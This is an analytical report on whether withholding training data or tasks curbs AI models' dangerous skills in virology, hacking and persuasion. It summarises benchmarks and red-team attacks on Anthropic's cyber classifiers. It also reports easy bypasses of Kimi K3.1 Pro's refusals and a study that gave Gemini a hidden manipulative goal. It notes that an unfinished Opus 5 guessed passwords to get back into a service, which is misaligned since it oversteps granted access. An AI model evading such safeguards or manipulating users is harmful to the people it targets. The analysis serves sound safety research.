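*Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two defensive uses of ESM-2 during the Covid-19 pandemic. One group scored every possible single change to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, to learn which changes the virus could tolerate. Another trained a version of the model on how fast past variants had spread and how well they evaded antibodies, to assess the effects of new mutations. A health agency could use such predictions to notice a dangerous variant early and choose the target for an updated vaccine, but someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want them too.

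Defenders respond more slowly in biology than in software, where a programmer who learns of a flaw can remove it. A vaccine maker who learns of a worrying mutation has to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine. Black and colleagues add that attackers can tolerate failure better, because a failed pathogen does less damage than a failed countermeasure. However, prediction is only a small part of making a vaccine or a weapon, and public health agencies have laboratories and staff that most attackers lack.

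Even the knowledge left in Evo 2 has defensive uses. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) use simple formulas like those Wei and colleagues tested to look for signs of danger in metagenomic data, the mixed DNA of everything in a sample.

### The virologists' objection

Virologists complain that these exclusions deprive them of tools that other biologists have. In *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) call the result a "safety-driven blind spot". To address this, they trained LucaVirus, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 15.7 million viral sequences covering most catalogued viruses.

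Its results suggest that the loss to defenders is real. In a test on 115 proteins from newly discovered viruses, chosen to be unlike the training data, LucaVirus correctly classified all of them by whether they form a virus's outer shell. A version of ESM-2 with three times as many parameters was right on 66 percent. LucaVirus also predicted which of 80 antibodies from recovered Covid-19 patients would bind to two strains of the virus, with 85 to 90 percent accuracy. Both skills would be valuable early in an outbreak.

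Pan and colleagues designed their model to analyse sequences but not generate them, which they describe as "safety-by-design". This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because predicting which variants would spread better is also a dangerous skill. They also mention access controls, but they have made the trained model and its data public.

*Protein Set Transformer*, which presents another virus model, defends the model's release on the ground that only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. This is weak reassurance, because a small amount of the right data can evidently teach a model a lot. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' larger models, removing the 0.11 percent of entries from human-infecting viruses damaged viral predictions nearly two thirds as much as removing the full 4.8 percent.

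Supporters of excluding viral data can reply that virologists don't need a general model, since specialised tools often do better on viruses. But those tools also need viral data, and attackers can use them too. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the US standards agency NIST that it expected no consensus on the best safeguard.

### Controlling the data instead

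If cheap fine-tuning can restore a skill, the data for the fine-tuning become the thing to protect. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting biological data into five levels:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of use |
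| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species or escape detection | Verified users |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approved uses |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, to avoid hindering the response.

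This would answer much of the virologists' objection, because a vetted laboratory could still train a model on the restricted data. Maiwald and colleagues' results also give it some support, because their models mostly needed training data on a viral family to become good at it. Restricting the data on one family should therefore hold back that skill without damaging other skills.

The proposal's largest gap is that it covers only new data, so the viral sequences that researchers used to fine-tune Evo 2 would remain public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous skills require laboratory measurements of what each mutation does, many of which nobody has made yet. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone and that the levels would need revision if this approach generalises. They also say the system can work in the long run only if every country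 with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. LucaVirus shows why, since a mostly Chinese team assembled its data and published it for anyone to use.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) calls for an embargo before a model's release, during which evaluations would take account of what the model could do with additional biological data. Biohub tested its newer ESM model for misuse before publishing the weights in 2026, according to its *ESMC 6B*. Biohub's website blocks sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, but that filter doesn't apply to downloaded copies of the model.

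Viruses are easier to filter out thoroughly than text about weapons, because the databases already label most viral sequences. The loss also falls more heavily on particular users. Few users of a general chatbot would notice that it had lost some specialised virology, but leaving viruses out of a biological model most affects people who track new variants and design vaccines. They can train their own model, as Pan and colleagues did, but publishing it gives everyone the skill that the makers of ESM3 and Evo 2 tried to withhold.

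## Leaving hacking out of training: Claude Opus and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Material that teaches a model to hack isn't labeled the way viral sequences are in databases. Much of the skill comes from ordinary programming that customers pay for, such as following how a program uses memory, running it, reading the error and trying again. A developer who wants a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking has to keep the programming in its training and leave out security material and practice at attacks. Anthropic did this in 2026 with several Claude Opus models, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did it with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

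### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

Anthropic had earlier assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. But when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the month of Mythos Preview, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills. That wording doesn't specify what the efforts were or how well they worked.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next models and intentionally left cyber tasks out of their training. It released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that any cyber skill the model shows "likely comes from general improvements in capability rather than targeted training". It gives nearly the same account of Sonnet 5, a cheaper model.

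Leaving out tasks is milder than filtering data. Opus 5 still learned from public web pages, which presumably included vulnerability reports, security blogs and the code of hacking tools, but it missed deliberate practice at hacking. If Rathi and Radford are right that later training only draws out what pretraining supplied, Opus 5 should have become a good hacker anyway, as long as training on ordinary programming drew out the same abilities.

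### Fable and Mythos: one model, two levels of access

Anthropic used access restriction alone for its most capable models. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations of a new large language model". Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

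The cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When it flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block it. These safeguards leave the model's hacking skill intact, so someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, while someone who stole those of Opus 5 would have a model that is worse at writing exploits.

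Opus 5 has both protections. Anthropic gave it nearly the same classifiers as Fable 5, reasoning that its cyber skills exceed those of Opus 4.8 and in some cases approach those of Mythos 5. So Anthropic still needed to restrict access after leaving hacking out of training. But leaving it out probably made it less risky to let Opus 5 search source code, since the model struggles to turn the flaws it finds into attacks.

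The classifiers held up fairly well in testing. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 100 hours attacking them and completed one of the example tasks, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. Two other companies completed none of the tasks.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic compared the hacking skills of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off. Four of its tests have published scores for all three models.

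The first uses software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes popular open-source programs. Anthropic chose about 830 places to feed input into 228 projects. The model gets a fully patched version with no hints about where to look, and has to find a remaining flaw and exploit it as fully as it can. The lowest score is for a crash that corrupts memory, and the highest is for taking control of which instructions the program runs.

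In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 and has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so an exploit that succeeds in the test would still have to get past those defences to break into a real user's computer.

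ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, much as an attacker would after an update. The benchmark divides the work into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses.

CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan a whole intrusion and carry it through several dependent stages, recovering from mistakes on the way. The simulated networks include monitoring that responds to intruders, and employees with varying awareness of security. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's challenges.

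The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the newer Opus covered:

share closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For Firefox, this is (52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8), or about 55 percent.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% | about 99% |
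| ExploitBench, code executions | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was clearly worse at exploiting them. On Firefox, Mythos 5 made at least partial progress in 225 of its 250 attempts and completed the exploit in 221. Opus 5 made at least partial progress almost as often, in 218 attempts, but completed the exploit in only 131. Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 172 and completed the exploit in 22. Among attempts with at least partial progress, the completion rate was 98 percent for Mythos 5, 60 percent for Opus 5 and 13 percent for Opus 4.8.

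ExploitBench results show a milder version of the same pattern. When the test software prompted models to continue after they gave up early, Opus 5 averaged 10.1 milestones and Mythos 5 averaged 10.8. Opus 5 closed 87 percent of the gap on that measure, compared with 75 percent on complete exploits.

The near tie at finding flaws may overstate Opus 5's skill. The programs had been patched, so some may have had no flaw left that either model could find. If that were true of about a fifth of them, neither model could score much above 80 percent, even if one were far more skilled. Opus 5's weakness at exploits also isn't equally large on every test. Anthropic describes it as approaching Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws that also tests exploit development, when both had two hours per task.

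SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. Some of it probably is, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than cyber training. Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5, which may mean that Mythos 5 is larger. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the weakness only "in part" to the avoided training, and also thinks the Mythos models have something that comes with size. A larger model might be better at the long, fiddly work of building an exploit even if neither model had practised it. However, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of other skills, which a difference in size alone would not explain.

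The two Opus models make a more informative comparison, because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training for both and released them eight weeks apart. Code executions on ExploitBench still rose from 2 for the earlier model to 99 for Opus 5. General progress in programming and reasoning gave Opus 5 far more hacking ability than any it lost by missing the practice, as one would expect if a strong general factor underlies these skills.

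### The same models inside a network

The UK's AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with access to one machine and must achieve a goal such as stealing particular data. It concluded that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview".

Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, a range whose 32-step attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, which adds basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23. No model had got further at the time, although Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, it did better on average than Mythos 5 but worse than Mythos Preview, the only model that had completed the range.

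These results are hard to reconcile with a model that had fallen well behind at hacking. The most likely explanation is that the ranges require different skills. AISI builds them around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, similar to the weaknesses behind the attacks of autumn 2026. Getting through them depends mostly on noticing such weaknesses, keeping track of a long plan and recovering from dead ends, which a good coding agent does routinely. Little of the work requires a new exploit for a hardened browser.

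However, Opus 5 closed only 41 percent of the gap on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations. The difference may come from the defences, since the simulated companies in CyScenarioBench have monitoring that reacts, while nobody responds to alarms on AISI's ranges. It may also be noise, because nine challenges and three ranges are small samples. AISI concluded only that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has access to them.

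A model can also get around security without being asked. During Anthropic's testing, an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Leaving exploit development out of training doesn't prevent this, because guessing passwords takes no special skill.

### Opus 5.5 and the end of the gap

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it matches or outperforms Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test the company reports.

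It isn't clear whether Anthropic still left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5.5. Anthropic began its summary of Opus 5's cyber results by saying it had not specifically trained the model for such tasks. It omitted that statement from the Opus 5.5 summary, which could reflect a change in training or only in wording. If the policy continued, general progress made up for the missing practice within two months. If Anthropic dropped the policy, the gap closed because the company stopped maintaining it, and the episode reveals little about how long a determined developer could keep one open. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so either way the cyber gap closed at about the same time as the general one.

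Anthropic then relied more on restricting access. It kept the same cyber policy as for Opus 5 but temporarily set the classifiers to block more borderline conversations, accepting more false alarms while it worked on their accuracy. The company had some reason for caution, because without these production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but also refused malicious requests least often.

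### Kimi K3: a gap that may have been accidental

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly compared it with leading American models, whose safeguards they had switched off, and with GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
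|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws with code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was therefore the strongest open model but far behind the American models, especially at the final stage of an exploit. It was relatively better at moving through a network, and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes similar strengths and weaknesses. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much more reliably than earlier open models. It made progress on the hardest challenges, which require original vulnerability research, but solved none of them.

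K3 did better on general benchmarks than these scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have taught K3 plenty of programming but very little exploit development.

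If that is right, restricting access to one model withheld the skill from another, and classifiers do more than protect against misuse by customers. But the evidence is circumstantial. AISI had already estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and K3's results fit that lag even if no distillation took place. GLM-5.2 also failed at the same final stage. K3 may have had less reinforcement learning than the models it was compared with, and its successor provides some support for this simpler explanation.

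### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Reinforcement learning covered hundreds of subjects at once. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

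The fullest account, Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew and its other skills improved, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in some of the general mid-training data and to some of the reinforcement-learning tasks, which were security tasks.

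Moonshot's finding also bears on Anthropic's policy. A company that never deliberately trains on cyber tasks can still end up training on many of them, because a large collection of programming problems will include some that involve hacking. To avoid them, the company has to actively look for them.

Moonshot made that search. It removed security-related data from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual protections turned on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

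| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solves four fifths of the tasks and is far better at them than K3. The two versions of K3.1 Pro are meant to differ only in the removed data, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

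The benchmark may also be very small. The four scores equal 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21, so it probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. With a few hundred tasks, the same percentages would be convincing evidence of a modest effect.

Several things could explain why the effect was no larger. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security data, and Rathi and Radford found that such misses quickly weaken filtering. Or the remaining programming tasks may teach most of what an exploit requires. This last explanation fits both K3.1 Pro's jump from 33 to 81 percent, which came after Moonshot had removed the security data it could find, and the progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

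Other developers have had the same experience. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 by applying its earlier recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. In Z.AI's own tests, the model scored higher than any other on CyberGym, a benchmark that involves reproducing known flaws. Z.AI released the model's weights in stages because of those gains. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

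### Moonshot's standard for release

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot does not want its published weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro lags behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says open models help defenders, for instance by letting more organisations check old software that seldom gets a security review.

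Comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models can understate its danger. Companies such as Anthropic keep classifiers in front of their public models, so ordinary attackers can't use most of those models' hacking skill. K3.1 Pro could be weaker than all of them and still be the strongest hacking tool an ordinary attacker can get. The standard also rises with every closed release, so it would permit any level of hacking skill three months after a closed model reached it.

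How K3.1 Pro compares with other open models matters more to an attacker choosing one. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to below it. In that narrow sense, Moonshot met a stricter standard than the one it set. But an attacker who cares about the difference can download DeepSeek's model instead, so one company's restraint achieves little unless its competitors do the same.

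They may come to share it for other reasons. A week before the release, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft was open for public comment, and it isn't known whether it influenced Moonshot. Under such rules, a company that publishes its weights worldwide would have reason to show that it had removed these skills.

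### The published weights

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Outsiders can now repeat Moonshot's test or try to train the missing skill back in, but as of early December no group appears to have published results from either. Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison unless it also releases the version without the cuts, which would defeat the purpose of the cuts.

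The outside safety test published so far concerns access restriction. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model almost always refuses direct requests for help with an attack, but that its refusals are easy to bypass. Anyone who downloads the model should therefore be assumed to have access to all the hacking skill that Moonshot left in it.

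Restoring what Moonshot took out would probably not be difficult in principle. Reports of known flaws are public, and a program can check whether an exploit works, so exploit development is well suited to reinforcement learning. The main obstacle is the model's size, because training and running close to 3 trillion parameters takes a large cluster of expensive chips. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a government or a large company could. The cut version already solves 81 percent of the tasks, so few attackers would gain enough from the remaining 9.5 points to justify the expense.

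### How much time withholding bought

Moonshot's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. K3 came out on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days later. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points in that time. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about 16 days of progress at the same pace.

Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, where the remaining tasks are the hardest, so the odds of success are a fairer measure. K3 solved 0.5 tasks for every one it failed, the released K3.1 Pro solved about 4.3, and the version without the cuts solved about 9.5. The extra training multiplied the odds by 19, and the cuts divided them by 2.2. If the odds grew at a constant rate, the cuts delayed progress by 27 days (99 × log 2.2 ÷ log 19, with rounding). By either measure the delay is weeks, and with so few tasks it could be close to zero.

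Anthropic's gap lasted longer, about two months between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, though the missing training may account for only part of it. Browser maintainers can fix many flaws in two months if they have a better model to search with, as the Glasswing partners did. Hospitals and factories that patch their equipment once or twice a year need more time.

Opus 5 could find flaws almost as well as Mythos 5, which is the skill defenders need most. It was weakest at building complete exploits, which mainly helps attackers, so an attacker using it would have to supply more of the expertise or accept more failures. This is a temporary example of the kind of capability profile that differential development aims for, in a commercial model that was still among the best at programming.

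Maintaining such a gap for longer would probably require stronger measures than either company has described, such as removing security text from pretraining or omitting low-level programming tasks that resemble exploit development. Those cuts would start to affect customers who write operating systems, browsers and device drivers. Moonshot's comparison doesn't help estimate that effect, because Maier's account of it gives no matching pair of scores for ordinary programming.

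## Can a model write well without being persuasive?

Making a model worse at hacking would inconvenience relatively few customers, but persuasion overlaps with things nearly every chatbot user wants, such as clear explanations, relevant evidence and good answers to objections. Persuasion would also help someone run a propaganda campaign or a fraud. Whether a developer can make a model less persuasive without making its writing worse depends on what makes the model persuasive.

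### Measuring persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after they read a message or talk with a model. A randomly chosen control group answers the same questions without seeing the persuasive argument. This group is necessary because people's answers change even when nobody argues with them, for instance because the first question made them think.

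Suppose average agreement with "The government should build more nuclear power stations" is 50 in both groups. After talking with a model that argues for the statement, the treatment group averages 62. The control group, which chatted about cooking, averages 52. The persuasive effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points. The same effect could come from everyone moving by ten points or a fifth of them moving by 50, so it doesn't mean that the model converted one person in ten.

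### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used this method with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

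The team first looked at scale, meaning the computation used in pretraining, which varied more than ten-thousandfold between models. Companies also train their models after pretraining in different and mostly secret ways, so a large model may be persuasive for reasons unrelated to its size. To remove this difference, the researchers gave a set of open models the same chat training. Among these, ten times as much computation added 1.83 points. It added 1.59 points across all models, and scale made no reliable difference among the companies' own models.

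In 2024, Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues reported diminishing returns to model size when a model wrote a single political message. The later results for conversations are somewhat similar, since each extra point of persuasion takes about four times as much computation. Persuasion therefore rises slowly with general ability.

Training after pretraining can affect a model's persuasiveness more than scale does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be equal in scale. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a model would need about 160 times as much computation to get the same gain from scale alone.

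The team also tried two kinds of training aimed directly at persuasion. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and it had no significant effect. The second used a reward model, a separate model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted shift. This method raised an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

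| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.32 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times the pretraining computation | 1.59 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

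Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how much people worry about it. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some experiments also the participant's age, gender, education and political party. No version added more than one point.

### Facts, true and false

Of the eight prompts the team compared, the one asking for facts and evidence worked best. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. So did telling it to use deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

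To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may explain part of the effect.

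The extra claims were also less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to supply information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

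False claims seem to be a by-product of this kind of persuasion, not the reason it works. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Imitating persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. A developer can therefore make a model more truthful without making it less persuasive, which helps its users but doesn't solve the problem of persuasion.

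### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including debaters and canvassers, who could win cash prizes. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

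| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

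That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI match a debater's message length and speed, at about 50 words per message and a delay of about a minute and a half. Normally it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

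The effect extends to behaviour. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But the AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation of about 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention, so the effects outside an experiment are probably smaller. A chatbot that someone consults every day has many more chances to influence them, but none of these experiments measured the effect of daily use.

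### Declining to add persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition in their experiments. Deliberate optimisation therefore accounted for roughly two fifths of the maximum. The true share may be somewhat higher, because many of the conditions in that average already included some optimisation.

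A developer can withhold only part of this. Anyone can type the prompt that asks for facts and evidence, and anyone with enough recorded conversations can train a reward model to pick persuasive replies from those the main model writes. The reward model doesn't change the main model, which must already have been able to write those replies. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can add a reward model no matter what its developer left out.

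The developer controls the training data, so it could keep persuasive conversations out of fine-tuning, although the evidence on whether this matters is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on persuasive data modestly increased attitude change, by 0.30 standard deviations, while a further stage of preference training added nothing. The study was not preregistered and each comparison involved a few hundred people, so the null result from the far larger British experiments deserves more weight.

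A developer may also make a model more persuasive without intending to. The LessWrong post *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* argues that leading companies are not training their models to be more persuasive. If that is right, GPT-4o's 3.5-point gain in persuasiveness between versions was a side effect of training it to be a better assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill rose in a similar way. A company that doesn't want its model to be persuasive would have to measure persuasiveness during training and look for the cause of each increase.

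### Removing what is already there

The remaining persuasion comes largely from quickly gathering relevant facts and fitting them to a question. Suppose a patient asks why she should finish a course of antibiotics when she already feels better. To answer well, a model has to explain what could happen if she stops, say how strong the evidence is, and address her worry about side effects. A model that couldn't do this would be less persuasive, but also worse at giving medical advice.

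The experiment with short, slow messages gives some idea of what a less persuasive model would lose. Limiting the AI to such messages reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 30 percent of the AI's effect. It also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned, and of how strong the arguments were, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. People can feel informed without being informed, especially when many of the claims are false, but customers pay for answers that feel informative. Even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

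Limits on length and speed are a form of access restriction. They could be useful in some cases, such as for accounts that post automatically in political forums. Applying them to every conversation would make the model much less useful to anyone who wanted a long explanation.

A more promising distinction is between explaining a subject and arguing for a position someone else has chosen. The models in these studies argued for chosen positions because they were instructed to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on nearly 13,000 people, and the models agreed to the persuasion task in every conversation. A developer could train a model to refuse such tasks, or to give the best opposing argument as well. This would also restrict access, and it would turn away a charity drafting an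 appeal or a student preparing for a debate.

### Manipulation as a narrower target

Many philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) adopts a version of this distinction. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, and is open about its aim. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It wrongs the listener even if it fails, which the paper calls process harm. If it succeeds and the listener acts against her own interests, the paper calls that outcome harm.

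This looks like a much better target than persuasion as a whole. The antibiotics answer needs evidence, but it doesn't need guilt, false urgency or a made-up claim that everyone else has agreed. A developer could train a model to avoid these tactics and lose very little useful writing.

Akbulut and colleagues tested how much manipulative tactics contribute, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use such tactics. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive or invent facts. A third group read cards with one-sided information. The topics were public policy, investing and food supplements, and the funds and supplements were fictitious to avoid real harm.

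In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8 percent of replies from the other model. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two models was not significant. On this topic, a developer could apparently remove most of the manipulation and leave nearly all of the persuasion, which would help keep the model useful but do little to reduce its political influence.

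The manipulative tactics mattered more on supplements and investing than on policy. On supplements, the model told to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards or the other model did. On investing, it was better at strengthening views people already held. Removing manipulation might therefore protect patients and investors more than voters. However, the researchers counted manipulative replies only in the policy conversations, so they can't say how often the tactics appeared in the other two.

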